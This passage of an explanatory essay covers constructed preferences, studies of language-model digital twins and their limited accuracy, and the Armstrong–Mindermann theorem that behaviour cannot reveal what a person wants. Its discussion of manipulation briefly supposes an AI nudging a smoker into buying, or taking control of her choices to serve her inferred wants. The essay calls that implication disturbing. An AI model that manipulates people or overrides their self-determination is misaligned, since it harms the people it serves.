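People also differ in how much happiness they want. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that 97% of people think being happy is better than being unhappy, and that over 70% would ideally be happier than they are now. But the ideal level of happiness varies between cultures and is highest in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, the "WEIRD" of the title. An AI that maximised happiness everywhere could give some people more of it than they consider ideal.

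### Whether there is a settled want to discover

Some experiments suggest that people often work out what they want only when they have to choose, and that the result depends on how someone presents the choice. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. In the explanations so far, by contrast, a person already has a want and pursues it well or badly.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the best-known example in the early 1970s and reproduced it in a Las Vegas casino, where people gambled their own money. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet wins nine chips on average, and gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they had to set a selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet asked more for the second.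 The usual explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the amount when they set a price. An AI that saw only these gamblers' choices would conclude that they preferred the first bet, but it would conclude the opposite if it saw only their prices.

A more surprising result has held up less well. In 2003 Dan Ariely and colleagues asked students whether they would buy goods such as a keyboard at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Students with the highest numbers then bid around three times as much for some items as those with the lowest. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg and colleagues tested similar effects with ordinary goods and found them much weaker.

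When a person's choices are inconsistent, behavioural economists often ask what the person would have chosen without the psychological error, and treat the answer as the true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has the authority to say what is good for the person, but the shell prevents it from getting what it wants. The economists who rely on this model assume that the inner agent is rational and never describe its psychology.

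Suppose a woman takes cake when the cake is at the front of a canteen counter and fruit when the fruit is. The layout doesn't clearly distort her choice, because the food has to be somewhere and she makes no error of fact or logic in either case. Even someone with her tastes and flawless reasoning might want cake after seeing it first. Reflection and full information might therefore not lead her to a single answer, which is a problem for the idea of a considered wish.

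Conflicts between a person's choices are also a problem for anyone who relies on those choices to avoid paternalism. Thoma (2020), discussing a book by Sugden, notes that economists can claim some humility when they let people judge their own interests. But when the choices conflict, somebody has to decide which ones count.

Defenders of purification think it does not need the inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned whether the criticism was fair, and in *‘On the Econ within’* Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they criticised. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. An economist could then ask which choice fits best with the woman's other beliefs and goals, without assuming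 that there is a perfect reasoner inside her. The answer is fruit if she is trying to lower her cholesterol, but there may be no answer if nothing else she cares about favours either option.

Many wants seem to survive changes in the question. The gamblers were choosing between bets of equal average value, so a small influence could change their choice, but few people would give up their children or their eyesight because the options were listed in a different order. Benjamin and colleagues' surveys provide some evidence about less extreme cases. Reversing the order of the scenarios did not systematically change how often choice and predicted happiness agreed. Across 13 scenarios, the share of people choosing an option typically differed by only five percentage points between those who answered just the choice question and those who also predicted their happiness. When the researchers raised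 the salary in the legacy scenario, 91% of respondents consistently rated the money more favourably, as people with a fairly settled trade-off would. The first two results are about groups, which can look stable even while individuals change their minds, and people do not always give the same answers when surveyed again.

The smoker's wish to avoid lung cancer would probably stay the same however the question was worded, but her choice between two similar brands might depend on which was at eye level. An AI might be able to discover her wish to avoid cancer by watching her. If the AI also arranged the shelf, it would be partly responsible for her choice of brand.

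## Digital twins and how well they predict individual people

To infer what a person wants from her behavioural record, an AI must be able to tell her apart from other people. A digital twin is a language model given detailed data about one person and asked to answer questions as that person would, so it tests this ability fairly directly. Market researchers already buy simulated customers of this kind, so their accuracy also matters commercially.

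*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a digital twin. The researchers recruited 2,058 Americans, who each spent nearly two and a half hours on four surveys. The first three contained 500 questions about people's background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, along with some classic experiments on biased thinking and decisions about what to buy. The researchers turned 412 of each person's answers into a long text, put it in a language model's prompt and had the model answer the other 88 questions as that person. Every twin used the same model, and only the text about the person changed.

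On a yes-or-no question, a twin scores 1 if its answer matches the person's and 0 if it doesn't. On a rating scale, the score falls as the distance between the two answers grows. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

People don't repeat their own answers perfectly either. When the participants answered the same 88 questions again in the fourth survey, typically about four weeks later, their new answers matched their old ones with an average accuracy of 81.72%. Researchers use this test-retest consistency as a benchmark because it seems unfair to expect a machine to reproduce someone's answers better than that person can. Twins running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.72%, about 88% of the benchmark, but random answers scored 59.17%, which is already 72% of it. The twins'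 score was a little over halfway between the score for random answers and the participants' own consistency.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins from interviews. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues, and the transcript went into the prompt for that person's twin. In the first version of the study, the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns that the 85% is not the share of answers the twins got right. Twins given only demographics, such as age and race, reached about 70% on the same measure.

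Park and colleagues have since rebuilt their twins with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. Twins given both an interview and survey answers gave the same answer as the person 72.8% of the time. People agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, and always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. Twins given only demographics scored 60.4%, barely better than that guess, so the interviews and surveys did add information about individuals. For about one question in ten, participants had stated the answer outright in the interview, so the model only had to find it. For about four in ten, the interview gave some basis for inferring the answer. For example, the model could infer that a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

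The extra data didn't help predict what people did when they had money at stake. The same participants played five games, including one in which a player decides how much money to share with someone else. None of these twins predicted people's choices more closely than the average choice did, and twins with interviews and surveys did no better than twins with demographics. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.

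### New questions for the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. The researchers, most of them at Columbia University, invited the original participants back for 19 new experiments, and 1,784 took part. The researchers registered the experiments and all 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not pick the most convenient results afterwards. The outcomes included whether people would share a particular article on social media and what they thought of algorithms that screen job applicants.

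Each twin was GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier answers in its prompt. For comparison, the researchers ran the model with less information or none, and drew some answers at random.

| Source of the predicted answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
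| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of personal answers were 0.002 more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation between twins' and people's answers improved more. It measures whether people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves, and it is 1 when the two rise exactly in step. A correlation of about 0.2 is weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

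They give an example of how twins can improve on one measure but not the other. One person rates her lack of control over her life as 2 out of 7, and someone with similar demographics rates his as 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins given more data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, but you could tell only from the second pair which person feels less in control. The extra data helped the twins rank people slightly better, but didn't bring them noticeably closer to anyone's actual answer.

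The errors followed patterns. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to the answers the model gave with no information about the person than to the person's own, and closer still to those it gave with only demographics. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example that a twin tends to answer as an average woman would instead of as one particular woman. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and their answers expressed more trust in people and technology than their humans' answers did.

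The twins were also too rational. Toubia and colleagues had already noticed this when they showed people and their twins a number, then asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number is supposed to pull estimates towards it, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, compared with about 10% of the people. Another question offered a vaccine that carried a 5% chance of death but prevented a flu with a 10% chance of death. About 45% of the people refused it, as did 4% of the twins.

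Excessive rationality may be the most serious of these errors for an AI learning what people want. A twin given the smoker's statements that she wants to quit and worries about her lungs might predict that she will act sensibly and turn down the next cigarette. A model that corrects people's mistakes instead of predicting them will be least accurate about the people who most need help.

Park and colleagues repeated some of the Columbia tests on their own twins, with better results. Twins that had both an interview and survey answers agreed with their human on 73% of questions and with a generic, uninformed model on 64%. Twins with only demographics still agreed more with the generic model than with their human. The richer data did not make the twins less rational in the money games.

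The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement between the two groups. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion, family and politics, which people talk about when they tell their life story. A personality test is much less useful for predicting whether someone would share a certain article. Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders couldn't tell how far the original interviews overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues have since compared all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar, but they have not released the interviews, for privacy reasons. Three of them also founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after designing the study and collecting the data.

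### How much of an answer is personal

A twin can score well without capturing much about the person it models, because most people's answers to a question are fairly close to the average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, August 2026) compared published twins and simulated respondents with the much simpler method of predicting that everyone will give the average of other people's answers to the question. The average was more accurate in all four data sets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. On the Twin-2K-500 questions it scored 75.56, against 72.65 for the twins.

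The comparison slightly favors the average over the twins, because the average uses other people's answers to the same question and the model had never seen any. But it shows that a high accuracy score proves little. Ahn and colleagues found six earlier studies that compared simulated answers with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none had checked whether the average would have done as well.

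Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts to see how well the twins predicted individuals. In the invented example below, a woman rates how much she likes three things on a scale from 0 to 100. Each answer is the sum of the four numbers before it.

| What she rates | Average rating | Her general tendency | Her particular taste | Noise | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping | 50 | +5 | +15 | +6 | 76 |
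| Opera | 45 | +5 | −25 | −2 | 23 |
| Spicy food | 60 | +5 | +10 | −4 | 71 |

She tends to rate everything 5 points higher than other people do, which the researchers call the person signal. The rest of her stable opinion about each thing, such as her dislike of opera, is her particular taste, which they call the person-by-item signal. Noise is the part that changes when she answers again. Someone who knew nothing about her and predicted the average rating for all three would be wrong by about 20 points each time and score about 80%.

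A researcher needs more than one set of answers to separate her tastes from noise. Suppose she answers again a month later and gives 64, 27 and 79. Her two ratings of camping average 70, so a researcher could treat 70 as her stable opinion and the 6 points on either side as noise. Ahn and colleagues did this with a statistical model for 2,057 people in the Twin-2K-500 data, each of whom had answered 37 of 49 suitable questions on two occasions.

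They found that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the average was stable and the other 38.8% was noise. Particular tastes made up 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points, and general tendencies only 6.4. The twins captured about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the particular tastes. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins never saw, captured 58% of the particular tastes, and would have captured more without the noise in those answers.

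These figures rule out the most charitable explanation for the twins' weak results, that people answer too erratically for anyone to predict them better. Most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's is stable, and the twins miss most of it. For now, asking someone a question directly is the best way to find out what she thinks about it.

It is less clear whether the twins lack information or fail to use what they have. The person-by-item signal they captured amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about which policies people supported, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions, although people's opinions were about as stable on both sets. A profile seems to help mainly when it contains something relevant to the question. But Ahn and colleagues also applied ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the same profiles, and it accounted for 15.35%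 of the variance in deviations, compared with 5.28% for the twins. Unlike the twins, the regression could learn from other participants' answers to each question, but its success shows that the profiles contained personal information that the twins did not use.

The twins' small predictive power came from information specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant in the Columbia experiments with someone else's twin, the share of variance the twin explained fell from 4.44% to almost nothing.

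### Newer models

Most of these results come from versions of GPT-4.1, which is old by the standards of late 2026, and there is only mixed evidence that better models make better twins. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1, set to give its most likely answer every time. Even then, its accuracy was 0.752 and its correlation 0.232.

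Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on the Twin-2K-500 data, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b. The models' accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, about the same as that of the original twins, and the two highest scores came from older versions of DeepSeek. Most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 classic biases, while the other models reproduced between five and seven. But these biases are average differences between groups of people, and a model can get better at reproducing them without getting better at telling people apart.

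*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether twins could replace some of the participants in an experiment. It similarly found that twins could reproduce the average effect while giving little information about which people differed from it. Newer models and richer profiles improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people a researcher would need.

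Park and colleagues, whose results with Claude Opus 5.5 are the most encouraging of the recent ones, also found that training could help. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, improved from 69.0% to 75.2% on the General Social Survey after training on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. The same training with demographics alone produced only 62.2%, so the model wasn't merely learning the average answers. However, the two trained twins that Ahn and colleagues examined captured less of people's particular tastes than the same models had before training. In one case, the twins of the Columbia participants, the model had trained on different questions from those in the test. Training on other people's answers may therefore be useful mainly for questions that many people have already answered, and an AI helping someone will often face questions nobody has asked.

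### What Facebook and friends can see

Earlier research reported better results for computers. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell predicted people's personalities from the pages and posts they had liked on Facebook. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-question personality test, according to the abstract quoted by MindBlog (2015). The computer's predictions correlated with the test scores at 0.56, while judgements by the volunteers' Facebook friends correlated at 0.49. According to The Stanford Daily's *Researchers find computers are better predictors of personality than friends, family*, the computer needed 10 Likes to judge personality more accurately than a colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse.

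These comparisons measured accuracy by how closely each judge's answers matched the person's own description of herself. A computer could never beat the person by that standard, because her own answers are the standard. The friends and relatives answered only ten questions about her, and short questionnaires are usually less precise, so the study may have understated what they knew.

Another of the study's results is more relevant to whether a machine can know people better than they know themselves. The computer's judgements helped to predict outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, and they predicted some outcomes better than people's own personality scores did. However, a personality score is only an indirect measure of something like drug use. Asking people directly would have been much harder for the computer to beat, at least if they answered honestly.

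Language models don't necessarily do as well with similar material. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave people's Facebook posts to four fairly old models, GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and had them take a personality test as the person who wrote the posts. The posts did not consistently make the models more accurate. The models did best with people who had middling personalities, which looks like the problem of the average again, since a guess near the middle of the scale is a good one for those people anyway.

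Friends, unlike Facebook, can watch how someone behaves. There is good evidence that other people can know a person as well as that person does, though Vazire and Mehl observe in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* that many people assume otherwise. Vazire (2010) argues in *Who Knows What About a Person?* that people are better judges of their own traits when those are hard for others to see, such as a tendency to worry, while others are better judges of traits that are flattering to have or embarrassing to lack.

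In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that people's ratings of their own intelligence and beauty had almost no relationship to reality. Vanity doesn't fully explain this, since some people rated themselves too low. Those close to them were often even more generous, but they did give higher ratings to the smarter and better-looking people. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes a 1996 study of people's later behaviour in a laboratory, such as how talkative or assertive they were. Acquaintances' judgements predicted this behaviour better than people's own judgements in nearly every comparison. In a report on her research project, Vazire concludes that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

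Like the friends, an AI with only a behavioural record can count how often the smoker loses her temper or breaks a promise, and it has no pride to bias the count. It has much less evidence of how anxious she feels on an ordinary evening. So machines will probably surpass people's knowledge of their own behaviour before they surpass their knowledge of their own feelings. Future feelings may be an exception, because a stranger's report predicted how the speed daters would feel much better than their own forecasts did.

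### Beating a person's own forecast

A digital twin is designed to reproduce a person's answers, including her mistakes about herself, so matching her past answers can't show that it knows her better than she does. Suppose a researcher asks a heavy smoker whether she will still be smoking in five years, and she says no. A perfect twin would also say no and be scored as correct. A machine that said yes would be scored as wrong, even though most of the heavy smokers in Gruber and Mullainathan's figures who made the same forecast as she did were mistaken.

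Beating her test-retest consistency would not be enough either, because a machine could do that without discovering anything about her that she didn't already believe. In the invented example, she first rated camping 76 and later rated it 64. A machine that had learned her stable opinion would predict 70, which is closer to her second answer than her first answer was, because it would have averaged out the noise in her answers.

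A better test would compare two forecasts of something that hasn't happened yet. The woman might predict whether she will still be in her job in a year, or how satisfied she will be with it, and the machine would predict the same thing at the same time. The researchers would keep the machine's forecast from her so that it couldn't influence what she did, then compare both forecasts with what happened. If the machine was closer to the truth across many people and many questions, it would know those things about them better than they did. That still wouldn't show that it knew what they wanted, because different wants can lead to the same behaviour.

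The machine should also have to beat a prediction based on the group average. A machine that predicted "still smoking" for all the heavy smokers who expected to quit would easily have beaten their own forecasts, but its prediction would apply to heavy smokers in general and couldn't identify which of them would quit. That is enough for some purposes. A doctor who knows that most attempts to quit fail can offer every patient extra help without knowing which ones will need it. But it isn't enough if the AI has to decide whether this particular woman means what she says.

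The twin studies above compared machines' predictions with people's answers and choices, not with people's own forecasts of them. The research on Facebook Likes and on acquaintances came closer to the right test, because it tested predictions of something other than what people say about themselves. But in both cases the comparison was with predictions based on people's descriptions of their own personalities, and people might have done better if asked to predict the particular behaviour.

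Satisfaction is harder to test than behaviour because a person lives only one of the lives she is choosing between. If she takes one job and the machine predicts that she would have been happier in another, nobody can check. Researchers could instead recruit many people who face a similar choice, show a random half of them the machine's recommendation, and ask everyone a year later how satisfied they are. If those who saw the recommendation were more satisfied on average, it would have given them useful information about their happiness that they didn't already have. To find out whether any of that information was specific to them as individuals, the researchers would still need a third group, who saw advice based only on what suits most people.

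## The proof that behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

Even if an AI had a perfect digital twin of a woman and could predict everything she would say or do in every situation, it could not work out what she wants without an assumption that observing her could not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They also argued, less conclusively, that a general preference for simple explanations would not be a sufficient assumption.

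A person in the model has a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. She also has a planner p, the process that turns what she wants into what she does, including all her reasoning, habits and biases. Feeding R into p produces her policy π, written p(R) = π.

A beginner who loses a game of chess and a grandmaster who loses on purpose to please a child might make the same moves. The beginner has a poor planner and a reward function that favours winning, while the grandmaster has an excellent planner and a reward function that favours losing. If they made the same moves in every game they ever played, no record of those games could show which of them wanted to win.

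Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI knows the human policy π perfectly from the start, so their result would still hold if the AI had more data. The AI only has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every number in a reward function is harmless because it doesn't change a person's choices. Several reward functions may also explain how someone behaves in familiar surroundings, as love of smoking and dread of withdrawal both explained the smoker's packet a day. The AI can find out which is right by watching her in new surroundings if it already knows her planner, which is how she turns wants into actions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can then be enough. Without knowing her planner, the AI can't tell which reward function is right even if it watches her in every environment.

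### Any want fits any behaviour

For any policy π and reward function R, however badly they seem to match, some planner produces π when given R. The proof uses a planner p that ignores R and always produces π, so p(R) = π whatever R is. Even a complete record of the smoker's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out that she wants lung cancer, or that she wants nothing at all.

The planner in this proof is contrived, since it has her whole policy written into it. Most people would object that nobody's mind works like that, and they are surely right. But their objection relies on a belief about minds, and the AI has only her behaviour to learn from.

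Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit any policy, and call them degenerate. The table applies them to a woman who smokes after dinner but never at her mother's house. The craving explanation, which uses invented numbers, is closer to what most people would say about her.

| Explanation | How she chooses | Reward for smoking after dinner | Reward for abstaining after dinner | Reward for smoking at her mother's | Reward for abstaining at her mother's |
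|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows her policy whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Craving | Takes the action with the highest reward, but a craving after dinner adds 1.2 to smoking | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

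After dinner, the craving raises the pull of smoking from −0.5 to 0.7, which is more than the 0.5 for abstaining, so she smokes. At her mother's she has no craving and abstains. The other rows lead to the same result in fewer steps.

All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so the AI could never rule any of them out by watching her, but they call for very different help. If she is indifferent, nothing the AI does can help or harm her. If she is greedy, she wants every cigarette she smokes, and the AI should keep her supplied. If she is anti-greedy, she always does the worst possible thing, and the AI should make her do the opposite, which includes smoking at her mother's. The AI has a reason to help her quit for good only if the craving explanation is right.

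### How wrong the AI could be

Researchers measure the cost of a wrong guess as regret, the gap between how well the AI could have done by the person's true reward function and how well it did. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for AIs that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function:

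max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Here π is the AI's policy, not the person's. Suppose the AI has one decision to make, whether to deliver the smoker's order or cancel it, and each outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst possible mistake leaves her 2 worse off, with −1 when she could have had 1. An AI that always delivers makes that mistake if she badly wants it to cancel, and one that always cancels makes it if she badly wants her cigarettes. If the AI tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is at most 1, half the worst case, and no other policy can guarantee less. This bound is for the worst case facing an AI that assumes nothing, so it doesn't predict how far wrong a sensible system would usually be.

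Judging whether an AI has manipulated someone also requires deciding what she wants. If the tobacco company's AI offers the smoker its discount on a bad evening and she buys, she may like a bargain. Or the discount may have put her in a situation where she acts against her own wishes, which is how Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's reward function. Disturbingly, their definition implies that if she pursued her reward function badly, an AI that had correctly identified it could get her more of what she wants by taking control of her choices. The definition even counts failing to make her perfectly rational as overriding her reward function. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet include anything like self-determination.

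### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Machine learning systems are often built with the same preference, so one might hope it would rule out the degenerate explanations, which look like tricks.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the simplest explanation that fits the smoker's behaviour needs a program a million bits long. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy, and an extra instruction can then turn that policy into a degenerate explanation. The greedy explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward. If the instruction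 for this takes 100 bits, the greedy explanation is at most 1,000,100 bits long. The indifferent and anti-greedy explanations are also at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost no complexity. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. Giving −p the reversed rewards, −R, restores the original signs, so the policy is the same. Reversing the craving explanation in this way gives one in which she loves smoking, with a reward of 0.5, and generally does the opposite of what she wants. An AI that accepted this explanation would try to get her to smoke at her mother's too.

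The proof of these steps assumes that the programming language can express the extra instructions briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, so they call their general claims about human policies semi-formal.

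They conjecture, but don't prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three arguments for this. First, people's biases are very detailed. For example, anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, deciding what counts as a bias takes many judgements that the behaviour doesn't determine. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and in 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes and haven't found one.

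A critic can accept every proved step and still reject the conjecture. Perhaps the simplest way to generate the smoker's behaviour is to describe her real wants and her real weaknesses. The degenerate explanations would then have to be built out of that description, which would make them slightly longer. That may be enough to rule in favour of the real description, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A reversal that added ten bits would make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. The real description may be complicated in absolute terms, and nobody may have found it yet, but as with physics, that doesn't show that a simpler explanation exists.

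The argument seems to apply to physics as well. Someone could "explain" the universe with no starting conditions and a single law listing everything that happens. Physicists don't take this seriously, partly because they can set up many different starting conditions and watch the same laws operate on each. Nobody can give the smoker different wants and see what her planner does with them. This makes her case harder than the physicists', though it doesn't prove the conjecture.

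The best argument for the conjecture is probably the one about judgements. An explanation of what the smoker wants has to include which of her actions are mistakes, while a list of everything she does can leave that out. If that information doesn't follow from the simplest account of her behaviour, including it makes the explanation longer. It might follow if one part of her brain stored her wants and another caused her errors. Brains probably aren't divided that neatly, and even with a good theory of the brain, people might still disagree about which parts an AI should serve and which it should correct.

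Occam's razor still fails under other measures of simplicity. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent explanation remains simple because it runs the policy only once. The greedy explanation seems more complex by this measure, since finding the best of ten actions requires working out what the policy would do ten times. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it also remains simple if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate explanation makes one of the two almost trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would still allow an explanation that treats the smoker as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

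### Brains and words

The theorem is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether an AI could learn more about what people want from how their brains produce that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think, from his confidence, that he has the tens. Both explanations fit the call, but they give her exactly opposite reward functions.

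If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could inspect how she decides whether to call. One version of her would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below half. But the engineer would have to be sure that a variable named "cards" represented cards. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, and the same wiring may fit more than one set of labels. Berridge could separate "liking" from "wanting" in rats only because he took lip-licking as a sign of pleasure. That assumption is sensible, but he could not have derived it from more precise measurements of dopamine.

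Asking people what they want does not solve this problem. The smoker says she wishes she could quit, which seems to rule out the idea that she has no wants, but everything she says is part of her policy too. Discussing the theorem's implications in *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) points out that one of the simplest explanations treats a person as fully rational and her statements as mere actions, much as a listener might treat a dishonest politician's speech. On this view, she says "I wish I could quit" because it is useful, for example to end a conversation with her doctor.

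An AI could try to learn which statements to believe from a database of statements labelled true or false. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong objects that the labels would be more human statements, open to the same doubts. He thinks someone has to start with an assumption, such as that people's expressions of regret are usually accurate, but he doesn't conclude that asking people is useless. "Normative assumption" is his term for any assumption that distinguishes between explanations that fit the same behaviour equally well.

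It is unclear how many such assumptions an AI would need. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the AI then understands what the words mean. It can then learn what people want from psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are so entangled that a few labels don't separate them. When the AI reads a psychology paper, it learns only that a psychologist wrote it, which it could have predicted. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the labels still wouldn't determine where one category ends and the other begins.

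Language models have made the optimistic scenario look more likely than it did in 2020, since they discuss biases and preferences much as people do. They don't contradict the theorem, because they learned from text full of people's judgements about what counts as a mistake, and their developers trained them on further judgements about which answers were good.

Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, suggested a way to use fewer labels. People often approve of something different from what they do. For instance, they are less impatient when they state a preference than when they act on one. If a person wants the same things in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This is a good idea, and it fits the smoker, who buys cigarettes and approves of quitting. But the difference alone doesn't show whether her buying or her approval is more biased. She may approve of quitting only because she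 knows her doctor would. Martin accepts that an AI would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias.

Researchers can also ask people to check their own decisions. In an experiment described in Nielsen's *When Choices Are Mistakes*, people reported which standard rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then chose between lotteries. They could then reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed, and many revised those choices to fit the rule. This supports treating a choice as a mistake if the person corrects it after seeing the conflict. However, Slovic and Tversky found that people sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other one, so whether a choice counts as a mistake may depend on who explains the conflict.

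### Agreement about anchoring

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. If so, an AI might be able to use them too.

Armstrong's favourite example is anchoring. In *Three anchorings* he imagines people pricing chocolates in situations that differ by one detail. If they offer more after considering a high random number, almost everyone calls it a bias, and nobody argues that they value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. If they offer more because the chocolates are delicious, everyone calls it a preference. If they offer less because the seller was rude, Armstrong expects people to disagree. In all three cases changing one detail changes the price, so the form of the behaviour can't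 explain why people judge the cases differently.

He attributes the difference to what people think is relevant. Someone buying chocolates cares about their taste but not about a random number. Rudeness is in between, and *Normative assumptions* adds that if the exchange were broadcast to the world, letting an insult affect the price would look perfectly rational. On this account, calling someone irrational mostly means that she responded to something that shouldn't matter. A commenter on the essay observes that a person who greatly enjoyed being anchored could reasonably pay for it, as others pay for a film. People call anchoring a bias because they know, from something other than prices, that it isn't the sort of thing anyone cares about.

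So agreement does supply some of the missing assumptions, and a system that classified anchoring as a bias and taste as a preference would already have escaped the degenerate explanations. But agreement helps least where an AI would most need it. Few people have much at stake in whether a random number affected what they would pay for chocolates. It matters much more to a smoker whether the cigarette after dinner is a lapse or a pleasure worth the harm, and economists have built respectable models of both. Armstrong's claims about the chocolates are also only predictions, since he didn't run the experiments with rude sellers.

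Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. In their comparison, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because what the smoker wants is arguably a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't fully reveal it. It fits better when someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. Calling her cigarette a lapse means that she should have acted differently by her own standards, so someone has to decide which standards are hers.

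*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's point to inverse reinforcement learning, arguing that it turns facts about how people behave into instructions for how an AI should behave. Designing an AI to be uncertain about a person's reward function only partly avoids this problem, because the AI may consider thousands of reward functions without considering that the person might not have one.

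### How economists separate wants from mistakes

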